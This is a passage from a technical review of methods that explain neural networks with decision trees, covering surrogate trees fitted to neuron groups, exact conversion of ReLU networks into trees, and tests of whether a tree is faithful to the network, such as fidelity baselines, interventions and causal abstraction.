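An explanation can be wrong because the groups lost information that the network uses, because the surrogate tree is too small, or because a forest predicted the wrong label. Running the network on the new input and reading the labels from its activations would remove the forests' errors. Reporting fidelity both with these labels and with the forests' labels would then show how much the forests contribute to the mistaken explanations.

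The forests also make the 94 per cent harder to interpret. A random forest is a capable classifier by itself, and it can easily separate seven classes described by 19 attributes. A forest trained directly on the classes might have done equally well without any information from the network, but Thiagarajan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Trees that test single neurons

The simplest alternative to grouping neurons is to treat each one as its own group with two states, on and off. Mouton and Davel (2022) did this for fully connected ReLU networks in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*. For one layer at a time, they recorded which neurons had an activation above zero for each training image. This gave each image a binary code, such as 0110 for a layer of four neurons. They labelled each code with the class of most images that share it and fitted a decision tree to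 the codes.

The table shows the results, averaged over three training runs, for a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on 55,000 MNIST images.

| Hidden layer | Different codes | Questions in the tree | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
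| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own code, and the tree needs thousands of questions. By the tenth layer, images of the same digit mostly share a few codes, and the tree needs only nine questions, the fewest that can separate ten classes.

This is a strong argument for taking the three-step method's groups from a late layer if the aim is a small tree, but such a tree also explains less. By then the network has done most of the sorting, and the tree mainly describes the result. In one of Mouton and Davel's trees for the tenth layer, the first question is whether neuron 66 is on, which happens only for images of 0. The tree doesn't show how the nine earlier layers recognised the 0. Mouton and Davel partly address this by showing, at each question, the average of all images for which the answer is "yes" and the average of those for which it is "no".

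Discarding rare codes also made the early trees smaller. In the fourth layer, keeping only codes shared by at least 100 images cut the tree from 33 questions to 9 and lowered its accuracy from 97.8 to 94.8 per cent. The discarded codes come mostly from unusual images, so the smaller tree describes how the network handles typical digits.

Binary codes can omit information that the network uses. In a narrower network, with 20 neurons per layer, four oddly drawn 5s had the same code in the fifth layer as 3,221 images of a 3. A tree given only this code cannot tell them apart, yet the network classified all its training images correctly, so later layers must have used the sizes of the activations. Mouton and Davel therefore call their trees approximations. They compare the trees with the network only by accuracy, so the trees' fidelity is again unknown.

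*Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) keeps the connections between layers by fitting a separate decision tree to each neuron. It first reduces each neuron's output to on or off, then fits a tree that predicts this state from the states in the layer before. The trees' outputs become the inputs of the trees in the next layer. The example network would need four tiny trees for the hidden neurons and one for the output. A network with 256 hidden neurons would need at least 256 trees, and a reader would have to trace an answer back through every relevant tree.

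### One tree per layer

A single tree with access to every layer would probably choose nearly all its questions from the last one, because the last activations are the most closely related to the answer. TreeView avoids this by using one layer at a time. *YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) avoids it by fitting a separate tree for the input and for each hidden layer, and combining the trees by boosting. The first tree predicts the network's raw outputs from the input. Each later tree uses the next hidden layer to predict the error left by the earlier trees.

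An input lands in one leaf of each tree, and the list of those leaves is its code. The code is similar to a meta-feature, but it records a leaf for each layer instead of a state for each group. A second, simpler model then describes, in terms of the raw input, what inputs with the same code have in common.

Zharov and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, trained on 25,000 reviews. Their three trees had two, two and four leaves, so there were 16 possible codes. They examined two codes that both led to a confident "positive", so the network's answers alone wouldn't have distinguished them. Reviews with the first code contained words of praise, while those with the second mainly lacked words of criticism, which is a much weaker reason to call a review positive.

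They also measured how often the boosted trees agreed with the network on the training reviews with each code, and found 100 per cent agreement for the first code and 94 per cent for the second. Breaking fidelity down this way would also suit TreeView, because an average can hide a leaf where the surrogate tree often disagrees with the network. Zharov and colleagues recommend withholding an explanation wherever the trees match the network poorly. In a test on artificial data, they set the error limit to exclude the 5 per cent of training points with the largest errors, most of which lay where data were scarce.

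The number of possible codes multiplies with every layer, so ten layers with four leaves each allow more than a million. Similarly, K groups with L states each allow Lᴷ meta-features, though real inputs usually produce only a small fraction of them.

### Questions that combine neurons

The trees described so far mostly test one neuron or one group per question. A sparse oblique tree tests a weighted sum of a few neurons:

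w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₀ ≥ 0,

where the z values are activations and most of the weights w are zero. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use such trees to replace the last part of an image network. They keep the convolutional layers, record the activations these produce for each training image, and fit the tree to the answers that the remaining layers give. The tree has to imitate only those remaining layers.

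Ordinary tree-fitting algorithms choose one question at a time from the top and never revise it. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán fix the shape of the tree in advance, then adjust all the questions repeatedly, starting with the lowest. At each fork, they take the training images that currently reach it, work out which branch would give each image the better answer, and fit a weighted sum to send each image down that branch. An L1 penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero. If all the weights at a fork become zero, every image takes the same branch and the fork can be removed.

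The trees are very small, often with just one leaf per class. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, one neuron helps tell shoes from bags by detecting the gap above the front of a shoe, where a bag would have a corner. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used knowledge of what neurons detect to edit a misclassified image so that the network classified it correctly. This is better evidence for an explanation than the tree giving the same answer as the network.

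This approach reverses the order of the three-step method. The neurons with non-zero weights at a fork form a group, but the algorithm selects them because together they separate certain classes, not because they behave alike. If several neurons are copies of one another, the penalty tends to keep one or a few and drop the others, so the tree doesn't show the duplication.

A short oblique tree can also be uninformative. A tree with the single question "is h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 − 0.5 above 0?" has only two leaves and reproduces every answer of the example network, but it just restates the output layer. The tree with three leaves is more useful because each of its questions refers to something a reader can check against the input.

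*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims for trees whose questions a reader can understand without further explanation. The trees test pieces of information whose possible values are symbols, and the paper's example sorts landscapes into seven kinds, such as swamp, forest and savannah. To build a tree from a network, the paper adds a step that creates a graph connecting the symbols. A group of hidden neurons has no such symbol at first, so a label like "state 2" means nothing to a reader until someone finds out what the group responds to.

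### Trees that test the raw input

Frosst and Hinton leave out the hidden neurons altogether. Each fork in their soft decision tree has a filter, which is a weight for every input, and the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b)),

where w · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, b is a bias, β controls how decisive the fork is, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each class. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, one can train all the forks at once, much like a neural network. The targets combine the true labels with the network's predictions.

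On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45 per cent accuracy when it learned from the true labels alone. When it also learned from a convolutional network that scored 99.21 per cent, it reached 96.76 per cent. The same calculation as for TreeView puts its fidelity to the network between 96.0 and 97.6 per cent. On positions from the game Connect Four, learning from a network raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. The first filter in that tree separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre, a distinction a player could understand.

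Frosst and Hinton present the tree as a replacement for the network. They write that it works in a completely different way from the network, so its filters aren't evidence about what the network's neurons do. To explain an answer, they follow only the most probable path, which involves eight filters. Averaging over all the leaves made the tree slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then involve all 255 filters. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán object to soft trees for this reason, and say that turning a trained soft tree into an ordinary one lowers its accuracy considerably.

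The table compares the methods by what a reader has to understand at each question.

| Method | Each question is about | Source of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| TreeView (Thiagarajan and colleagues) | The state of a group of neurons | Fitted to meta-features |
| Binary codes (Mouton and Davel) | Whether one neuron is on | Fitted to the codes of one layer |
| YASENN (Zharov and colleagues) | The activation of one neuron, or one raw input | Fitted to the network's raw outputs, one tree per layer |
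| Sparse oblique trees (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán) | A weighted sum of a few neurons | Fitted to the answers of the last layers |
| Neural-backed trees | Which set of classes fits better | Merge tree over output weights, then more training |
| Soft trees (Frosst and Hinton) | A weighted sum of all inputs | Fitted to labels and the network's predictions |

Of these, only TreeView has questions about groups of neurons that behave alike, so it is the closest to the three-step method. However, its published evidence is among the thinnest.

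### Exact conversion

Unlike the fitted trees, an exact tree always gives the same output as the network, because it follows the network's own calculation. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives an algorithm for ReLU networks, and *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the idea to many other designs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree.

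The conversion works because a ReLU neuron either passes its weighted sum through unchanged or outputs zero. Suppose the first layer has weights W and biases b, and let a be its on-off pattern, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The weighted sums in the next layer, with weights V and biases c, are then

V diag(a)(Wx + b) + c = (V diag(a) W)x + (V diag(a) b + c),

where diag(a) is a matrix with the pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it silences the neurons that are off. Once we know the pattern, both brackets on the right contain only fixed numbers. Whether a neuron in the second layer is on therefore depends on a weighted sum of the raw inputs, just as in the first layer, but the weights differ from one pattern to another.

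The tree has the first neuron's test at the top, the second neuron's test on both branches below it, and so on through the layer. At the end of each branch, the layer's pattern is complete and determines the weights for the next layer's tests. After the last hidden neuron's test, each leaf holds a linear formula for the output.

Aytekin says the conversion works for any activation function, but with a smooth function such as tanh, each neuron would need infinitely many branches. A finite tree requires approximating the function with straight line segments, so the tree no longer matches the network exactly.

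### How large an exact tree gets

Each hidden ReLU neuron doubles the number of leaves. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 filters already leads to 2⁶⁴ branches. The network in the TreeView demonstration has 256 hidden neurons, so its tree would have 2²⁵⁶ leaves, or about 10⁷⁷.

Many of these leaves are impossible to reach. The example network has 16 nominal on-off patterns, but h1 and h2 are both on exactly when x1 + x2 is above 1, so they are never in different states. Neuron h3 is on when x3 is above 0, and h4 when x3 is above 0.5, so h4 is never on without h3. If the inputs can be any real numbers, that leaves two possibilities for the first pair and three for the second, or six patterns in all:

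| x1 + x2 | x3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | At most 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| At most 1 | Above 0, at most 0.5 | x3 − 0.5 | 0 |
| At most 1 | Above 0.5 | 3x3 − 1.5 | 1 |
| Above 1 | At most 0 | 3x1 + 3x2 − 3.5 | 1 if the score is positive |
| Above 1 | Above 0, at most 0.5 | 3x1 + 3x2 + x3 − 3.5 | 1 if the score is positive |
| Above 1 | Above 0.5 | 3x1 + 3x2 + 3x3 − 4.5 | 1 |

With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, x3 can't lie between 0 and 0.5, and only four patterns remain.

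For a single hidden layer, geometry limits the number of reachable patterns. Each neuron's test divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, and d such boundaries in n dimensions create at most

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, n)

regions, where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from d. Twenty neurons with three inputs can therefore produce at most 1,351 patterns, compared with 2²⁰, or about a million, nominal ones. The saving disappears when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because the sum then equals 2ᵈ. A layer of 100 neurons that reads 784 pixels gets no help from this limit.

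Aytekin demonstrates pruning on a network with four hidden neurons, trained to compute x² from a single input x. The exact tree has 16 leaves, but many of its questions are redundant. For example, if x is below −1.16, the tree doesn't need to check whether it is below 0.32. Removing such questions reduces the tree to five leaves, each with its own straight line, and makes it easy to read. Its boundaries aren't symmetrical around zero, so the network didn't learn that x² is the same for x and −x. Below −1.16 and above 1, the network's output follows a straight line, so its error grows as x moves further out.

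*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) prunes the tree in two ways. It removes questions that earlier answers already settle, and it merges parts of the tree that compute the same function. After merging, two branches can lead to the same node, so the result is a graph rather than a tree, which the paper calls a typed affine decision structure. One example is a network that computes |x − y| with two hidden neurons, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). Two neurons have four on/off patterns in principle, but these two can never both be positive, and asking whether x is greater than y is enough to choose between x − y and y − x. In the worst case, the structure still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

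*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent attempt found to control the tree's size. Its formula for the full tree gives the same exponential growth, so the method builds only the branches that at least one training input reaches. Each training input has exactly one pattern, so the tree can't have more leaves than there are training inputs. For the TreeView demonstration, that means at most 2,310 leaves instead of 10⁷⁷.

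On three small data sets, the running time of Monke and colleagues' method grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for the algorithm from *Towards Interpretable ANNs*. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden neurons, they estimate that their method would take 3 to 30 minutes but need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. They expect that complex networks and image data may still be too large for it.

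Leaving out branches also weakens the guarantee. The tree is exact for the training inputs and for any new input with a pattern that occurred in training, but a new input with a different pattern has no branch until someone adds one. Mouton and Davel's counts suggest that this would happen constantly in some networks. In the first layer of their wide MNIST network, 55,000 training images had 54,739 different patterns, so the tree would need a separate branch and formula for almost every training image, and probably for nearly every new image too.

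### Why an exact tree can still be unreadable

Even a well-pruned exact tree may be no easier to understand than the network. Aytekin's tree for x² is readable because there is only one input, so every question reduces to whether x is above or below some number. With 19 attributes, each question is whether a weighted sum of 19 numbers is above zero, and with a small photograph the sum has hundreds or thousands of terms. An unpruned path contains one such question for every hidden neuron, so in the TreeView network it would contain 256 weighted sums, followed by a formula with 19 weights for each of the seven classes.

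Many of the questions also don't affect the class. In the example, the first two rows of the table have different formulas but the same class. Three questions and four leaves are enough to get the class right for all real-valued inputs: whether x3 is above 0.5, whether 3x1 + 3x2 is above 3.5, and whether 3x1 + 3x2 + x3 is above 3.5. A "yes" to any of them means class 1. The last question matters only for inputs other than 0 and 1, such as x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.5, x3 = 0.4. The tree based on groups needs only two questions and is right whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

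Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand. They use the exact tree as a reliable basis for a simpler explanation. They calculate how much each input contributes to an answer from the formulas in the leaves, and give the user those figures instead of the tree.

Exact trees also let a computer compare models. Schlüter and colleagues can subtract one decision structure from another to find every input on which two networks differ. A surrogate tree whose questions are linear conditions on the raw inputs has the same form, so subtracting it from the network's exact tree could show exactly where the two disagree. In the example, when x1 and x2 are both 0, the tree based on groups is wrong whenever x3 is above 0.5 and below two-thirds. Subtraction takes a lot of computation for larger networks, because the result can grow with the product of the two structures'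 sizes.

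## Testing whether the tree explains the network

A tree can have high fidelity to a network without being faithful to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw the same distinction, between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer. Testing starts with fidelity because it is easy to measure. The later tests take more work but can reveal faults that fidelity misses.

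### Fidelity and its baselines

Fidelity should be measured on held-out inputs that were not used to train the network, group its neurons or fit the tree, because a large enough tree can memorise the network's answers to the inputs it was fitted to.

Suppose someone fits a tree to the example network using only the inputs (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The groups {h1, h2} and {h3, h4} come from the weights, because the activations on these four inputs don't distinguish the two groups. The network gives class 0 for the first three inputs and class 1 for the last. Asking whether {h3, h4} is active is enough to reproduce all four outputs, so the algorithm stops after that question. The resulting tree matches the network on seven of the eight possible inputs. It fails at (1, 1, 0), where {h3, h4} is inactive but h1 and h2 raise the score to 2.5.

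Matching four out of four is also only a small improvement, because a tree with no questions that always gives class 0 matches three. If a network gives the same class to 95 per cent of its inputs, a tree that always gives that class has a fidelity of 95 per cent. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the figure for such a tree.

A stricter baseline is a tree trained on the true labels, without access to the network. Lal and Mithal compare this baseline with a tree that imitates the network, using small networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. Each network makes a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a car is acceptable given its price and technical features. The imitating tree is a simple version of TREPAN, trained on the network's outputs for the training data with no further queries to the network. Both trees split on the raw inputs.

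| Data | Fidelity of imitating tree | Fidelity of tree trained on true labels | Imitating tree, network's errors only | Tree trained on true labels, network's errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.9% | 94.1% | 85.5% | 83.4% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 82.0% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Nursery places | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 93.1% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

On three of the four data sets, the tree trained without the network agrees with the network almost as often as the tree trained to imitate it. High fidelity on those three mostly shows that the tree and the network learned the same task. Imitation makes a large difference to agreement only on the contraception data set.

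The last two columns cover test inputs that the network gets wrong. With only two classes, a tree that agrees with the network on such an input makes the same mistake. The published rates for cars are consistent with a test set of 346 cars and 13 network errors. The imitating tree repeats five of those errors and the other tree repeats six. The one-car difference is not meaningful, but a tree that repeats only five of 13 errors does little to explain why the network makes them. A limited search found no fidelity figures for surrogate trees from 2025 or 2026, so these older ones are the best available.

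The three-step method needs one more baseline, a tree built from random groups of neurons. In the example, a tree that tests only whether h1 or h3 is active matches the network on all eight inputs, although it groups neurons with different roles and ignores h2 and h4. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that the groups are valid. To pass this first test, the method's tree should match the network more often than the constant answer, the tree trained on true labels and the trees built from random groups do, overall and on the inputs the network gets wrong.

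### Fidelity on unfamiliar data

Held-out inputs usually contain the same coincidences as the training data. If every available input is one of the four used above, the one-question tree will have perfect held-out fidelity no matter how many examples someone collects.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how well simplified models match the original on unfamiliar data. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers had to predict closing brackets, each matching the type of an opening bracket at least ten positions earlier. Some test strings had a familiar arrangement of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types. Others had new arrangements or deeper nesting.

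Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the second layer attends to. In one version, they clustered the vectors and replaced each with the nearest cluster centre, which loses information much as TreeView's labels do. In another, they kept only the few dimensions that account for most of the variation. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its predictions often differed from the original's, although the original model handled them almost perfectly.

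A third simplification made each position attend to a single earlier bracket. This version matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore make a network look worse or better at handling unfamiliar inputs than it is.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and the unfamiliar data were in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. For these, simplifying one attention head cut agreement with the original model to 75 per cent on Java and as low as 61 per cent on the other languages. However, deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap.

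Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and loses finer ones that matter on harder inputs. Forming the clusters from more varied data might help. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, but they expect that simplifying several together could widen the gap between the simplified model and the original. This is a concern for a surrogate tree because it reduces a whole layer to a few labels.

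This test requires inputs from another source or constructed inputs that break known coincidences, as (1, 1, 0) does in the example. Fidelity on these inputs should stay close to its held-out value. If it falls, the tree describes the network only on data like those used to build it.

### Refitting the tree with different choices

On the four inputs used above, splitting on {h1, h2} works as well as splitting on {h3, h4}, so the algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily, perhaps with a random seed. Both possible trees match the network on all four inputs, but they give different outputs on four of the eight possible inputs. Refitting the tree with several seeds would reveal that the data don't determine which group matters.

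The same check applies to the sample of inputs, the number of groups and the number of states per group. The network should stay fixed. A retrained network may work differently, so a change in the tree would not show that the explanation is unstable.

Two trees that each have a fidelity of 95 per cent on the same inputs must agree with each other on at least 90 per cent of them, so their agreement on those inputs proves little. Comparing them on unfamiliar inputs is more informative. Comparing their answers is also more useful than comparing their shapes, because a tree that tests x3 first and one that tests it last can be equivalent.

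Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example of explanations that differ in form but not in function in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that reproduce a particular behaviour. The behaviour was copying, in which a language model sees a sequence of tokens once and must continue it when it appears again. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that ranged from rare to common.

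The circuits differed between rare and common tokens, and even between repeated runs with equally common tokens. But circuits found with tokens from one frequency range generally worked on tokens from the others. In all models but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the circuits for each rule.

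*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so differences between refitted trees may not be harmless. To pass, the refitted trees should give nearly the same answers on unfamiliar inputs, and the most important neurons should fall into the same groups each time.

### Changing a group's activations

A fidelity test only observes the network, whereas an intervention test changes a group's activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the tree predicts the new output. The tests of single groups described earlier make similar changes but don't compare the results with a tree.

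If we set h3 and h4 to zero on the input (1, 1, 1), the score becomes 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the network still gives class 1. But {h3, h4} is now inactive, so the one-question tree gives class 0 and fails. The two-question tree from the previous section also checks {h1, h2}, which is still active, so it gives class 1 and passes.

The one-question tree fails even though it gave the right answer for (1, 1, 1) before the change. Setting h3 and h4 to zero puts the hidden layer in the same state that (1, 1, 0) produces, and (1, 1, 0) is the input this tree gets wrong. The intervention therefore reveals the fault without requiring us to find that input.

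This test works only if the tree's labels come from the activations. In TreeView, random forests predict the labels from the raw input, so changing the activations can't change the tree's prediction. For example, setting h3 and h4 to zero at (0, 0, 1) changes the network's prediction to class 0, but a forest would still label {h3, h4} active.

Replacing activations with zero can also wrongly suggest that a group of neurons stores particular facts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference,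 because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they distinguish one capital from another. A tree couldn't use such a group, because the group has only one typical state.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one group's activations with those from another input, the source. The test above used (1, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 0) as the source. The table shows how three trees perform over every pair of base and source inputs when the replaced group is one that the tree splits on.

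| Tree asks about | Fidelity, four inputs | Fidelity, all eight | Agreement after swaps, four inputs | Agreement after swaps, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {h3, h4} only | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 13 of 16 | 56 of 64 |
| {h1, h3} only | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 13 of 16 | 49 of 64 |
| {h3, h4} and {h1, h2} | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 | 64 of 64 |

All three trees have perfect fidelity on the four inputs, but swaps using only those inputs identify the correct tree. The tree based on {h1, h3} is the clearest example of fidelity without faithfulness. It matches the network on every possible input but fails 15 of the 64 swaps, because h2 and h4 keep their base values and can still make the score positive.

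A good tree should match the network on nearly all swaps, for every group it uses and for several groups at once. A failure matters less when the swap creates a combination that never occurs naturally. If x3 were on exactly when x1 and x2 were both on, (1, 1, 0) would never arise, and the one-question tree would predict the network's answer on every naturally occurring input but still be wrong about how the network computes it.

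### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide a formal version of the intervention test. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The network is a detailed causal model whose variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. The tree is a simpler one, whose variables are the inputs, the groups' labels and the class. An alignment connects the two models:

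- It divides the network's variables into non-overlapping sets, one for each variable in the simpler model, plus a set for those that the simpler model ignores.
- It gives each set a map, π, that turns the set's values into a value of the corresponding variable.

In the example, the map for {h1, h2} turns the activations (0, 0) into "silent" and (1, 2) into "active". Together, the maps form a function τ that translates a state of the whole network into a state of the tree. A second function, ω, translates interventions. For instance, it turns "set h3 and h4 to zero" into "set the label of {h3, h4} to silent". The tree is a causal abstraction of the network if

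τ(network after intervention i) = tree after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. We can either change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the tree, and both routes must lead to the same state. For the one-question tree at (1, 1, 1), the first route gives class 1 and the second gives class 0.

This condition either holds or fails, which is too strict for most real explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this criticism, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats approximate abstraction as the practical aim for large networks. A common graded measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output. The last two columns of the table above show it for the three trees. Geiger and colleagues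 point out that ordinary agreement on inputs and outputs is the special case where the base and the source are the same input. Fidelity therefore covers only the swaps that change nothing in the network.

Causal abstraction doesn't test the order of the tree's questions. A tree that starts with the question about {h1, h2} gives the same class as the original tree for every combination of labels, so it passes too. The order helps a person find the answer, but it isn't evidence that the network calculates anything in that order.

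A high score also means little if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two. They then aligned language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, a task such models can't do. With flexible enough maps, interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100 per cent. The agreement came from fitting the map, so it showed nothing about how the models work.

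The three-step method is less exposed to this problem because its maps are simple. Each group is a set of neurons, and its label is the typical state nearest to its activations. But the flexibility returns if someone tries hundreds of groupings and keeps the one with the best score. To guard against this, they should choose the grouping using some swaps and report its score on different ones. They can also search for groups that fit the same tree in an untrained network. If that search also succeeds, the search procedure is too flexible to support any conclusion.

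### More than one explanation can pass

In the example network, each of nine sets of hidden neurons reproduces all eight classes on its own. A set works if it includes at least one of h1 and h2 and at least one of h3 and h4. This is not a problem for a tree based on groups, because all nine sets follow the rule "(x1 and x2) or x3".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found explanations that conflict. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check large numbers of possible explanations, in two ways:

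- Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations.
- Starting from the algorithm, they tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had some.

They then trained many more networks on simple logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s,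 the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Yavuz found alternatives in ordinary language models too, using questions that take two steps to answer. One asks about the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, so a model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about only the first step. This often made the models favour the intermediate answer, Simba.

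Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz based this result on the models' scores for the two answers and didn't check the text they would generate for these pairs of subsets. Still, it suggests that a tree could use one set of neurons and overlook another that has the same effect.

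Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case where two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so there is no reason to prefer either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge faithfulness against the network's own internal computation and argue that the ideal explanation by this standard is unique. Even if they are right, a test that several conflicting explanations pass can't show which of them is closest to that ideal.

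Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. The other is to make the tests stricter, for instance by requiring evidence that the parts left out of an explanation don't matter. For a tree, this means replacing the values of the neurons it ignores with their values on another input and checking that the network's class stays the same. The tree based on {h1, h3} fails this test. With (0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 1) as the source, giving h2 and h4 their source values changes the network's answer from class 0 to class 1, while the tree still gives class 0.

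### Whether people can predict the network

A tree can pass all these tests and still be no use to the person reading it. Lal and Mithal count their rules to measure how easy the rules are to understand. The count can show that an explanation is too long, but not that a short one is clear.

A direct test would be to ask people to predict the network's answers on new inputs, with only some of them given the tree. A third set of participants could get a plausible tree from a different network, to check that any benefit comes from the tree's information about this network. Participants would also need descriptions of the groups of neurons to answer the questions in the tree by looking at the input.

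People can often predict a network's answers without an explanation, so the choice of test inputs matters. TreeView's network apparently classifies about 96 per cent of its image patches correctly, so someone who recognises every patch could predict its answer about 96 per cent of the time by naming the correct class. The test should therefore include many of the network's errors, and questions about what the network would answer if part of an input changed.

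For the tree to pass, people given the right tree should predict the network's outputs better than both comparison groups, especially on inputs the network gets wrong and on changed inputs. If they follow the tree exactly, their success rate on a set of inputs equals the tree's fidelity on that set. Someone who scores lower is misreading the questions or the descriptions of the neuron groups.

### Is an approximate tree worth having?

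The main objection to an approximate tree is that people will believe it because it is easy to read. Suppose class 1 in the example means that a bank refuses a loan, and an applicant's input is (1, 1, 1). According to the one-question tree, setting x3 to 0 is enough to get the loan. The applicant does this, but the network also refuses (1, 1, 0). Without the tree, the applicant would at least have known that the reason was unclear. Friedman and colleagues raise a similar safety concern, that people may rely on a simplified model to predict what a network will do in new situations.

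One reply is that an exact explanation may be too long to use. Lal and Mithal's exact rule list for the income data has 12,802 rules, although the network has only nine hidden neurons. Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example cuts the list to 553. The shorter list still matches the network on 99.2 per cent of test inputs and 98.2 per cent of its errors. An approximation this close is useful, and anyone who knows these figures can decide how far to trust it.

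A high overall fidelity can hide a serious weakness. For nursery places, the shortened list has a fidelity of 98.5 per cent overall but only 53.1 per cent on the inputs the network gets wrong. Reporting fidelity separately for each leaf also helps. In the one-question tree, the leaf for class 1 matches the network on all four of its inputs, while the leaf for class 0 matches it on three of four. The applicant would know from these figures that class 0, the promise of a loan, was the less reliable answer.

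How much the tree's errors matter depends on what the tree is used for. Measuring its fidelity on held-out data, leaf by leaf, is enough for summarising how the network treats a familiar population. If the tree is used to advise people on changing an input, it needs to be tested on inputs with that change, because errors measured on familiar data may not carry over. Showing that a group of neurons causes an answer requires intervening on that group. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar argument against the view that explanations are descriptive statistics of a function, which is that many claims in interpretability are about what a component does and need causal evidence to evaluate.

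## What to do when one neuron serves several functions

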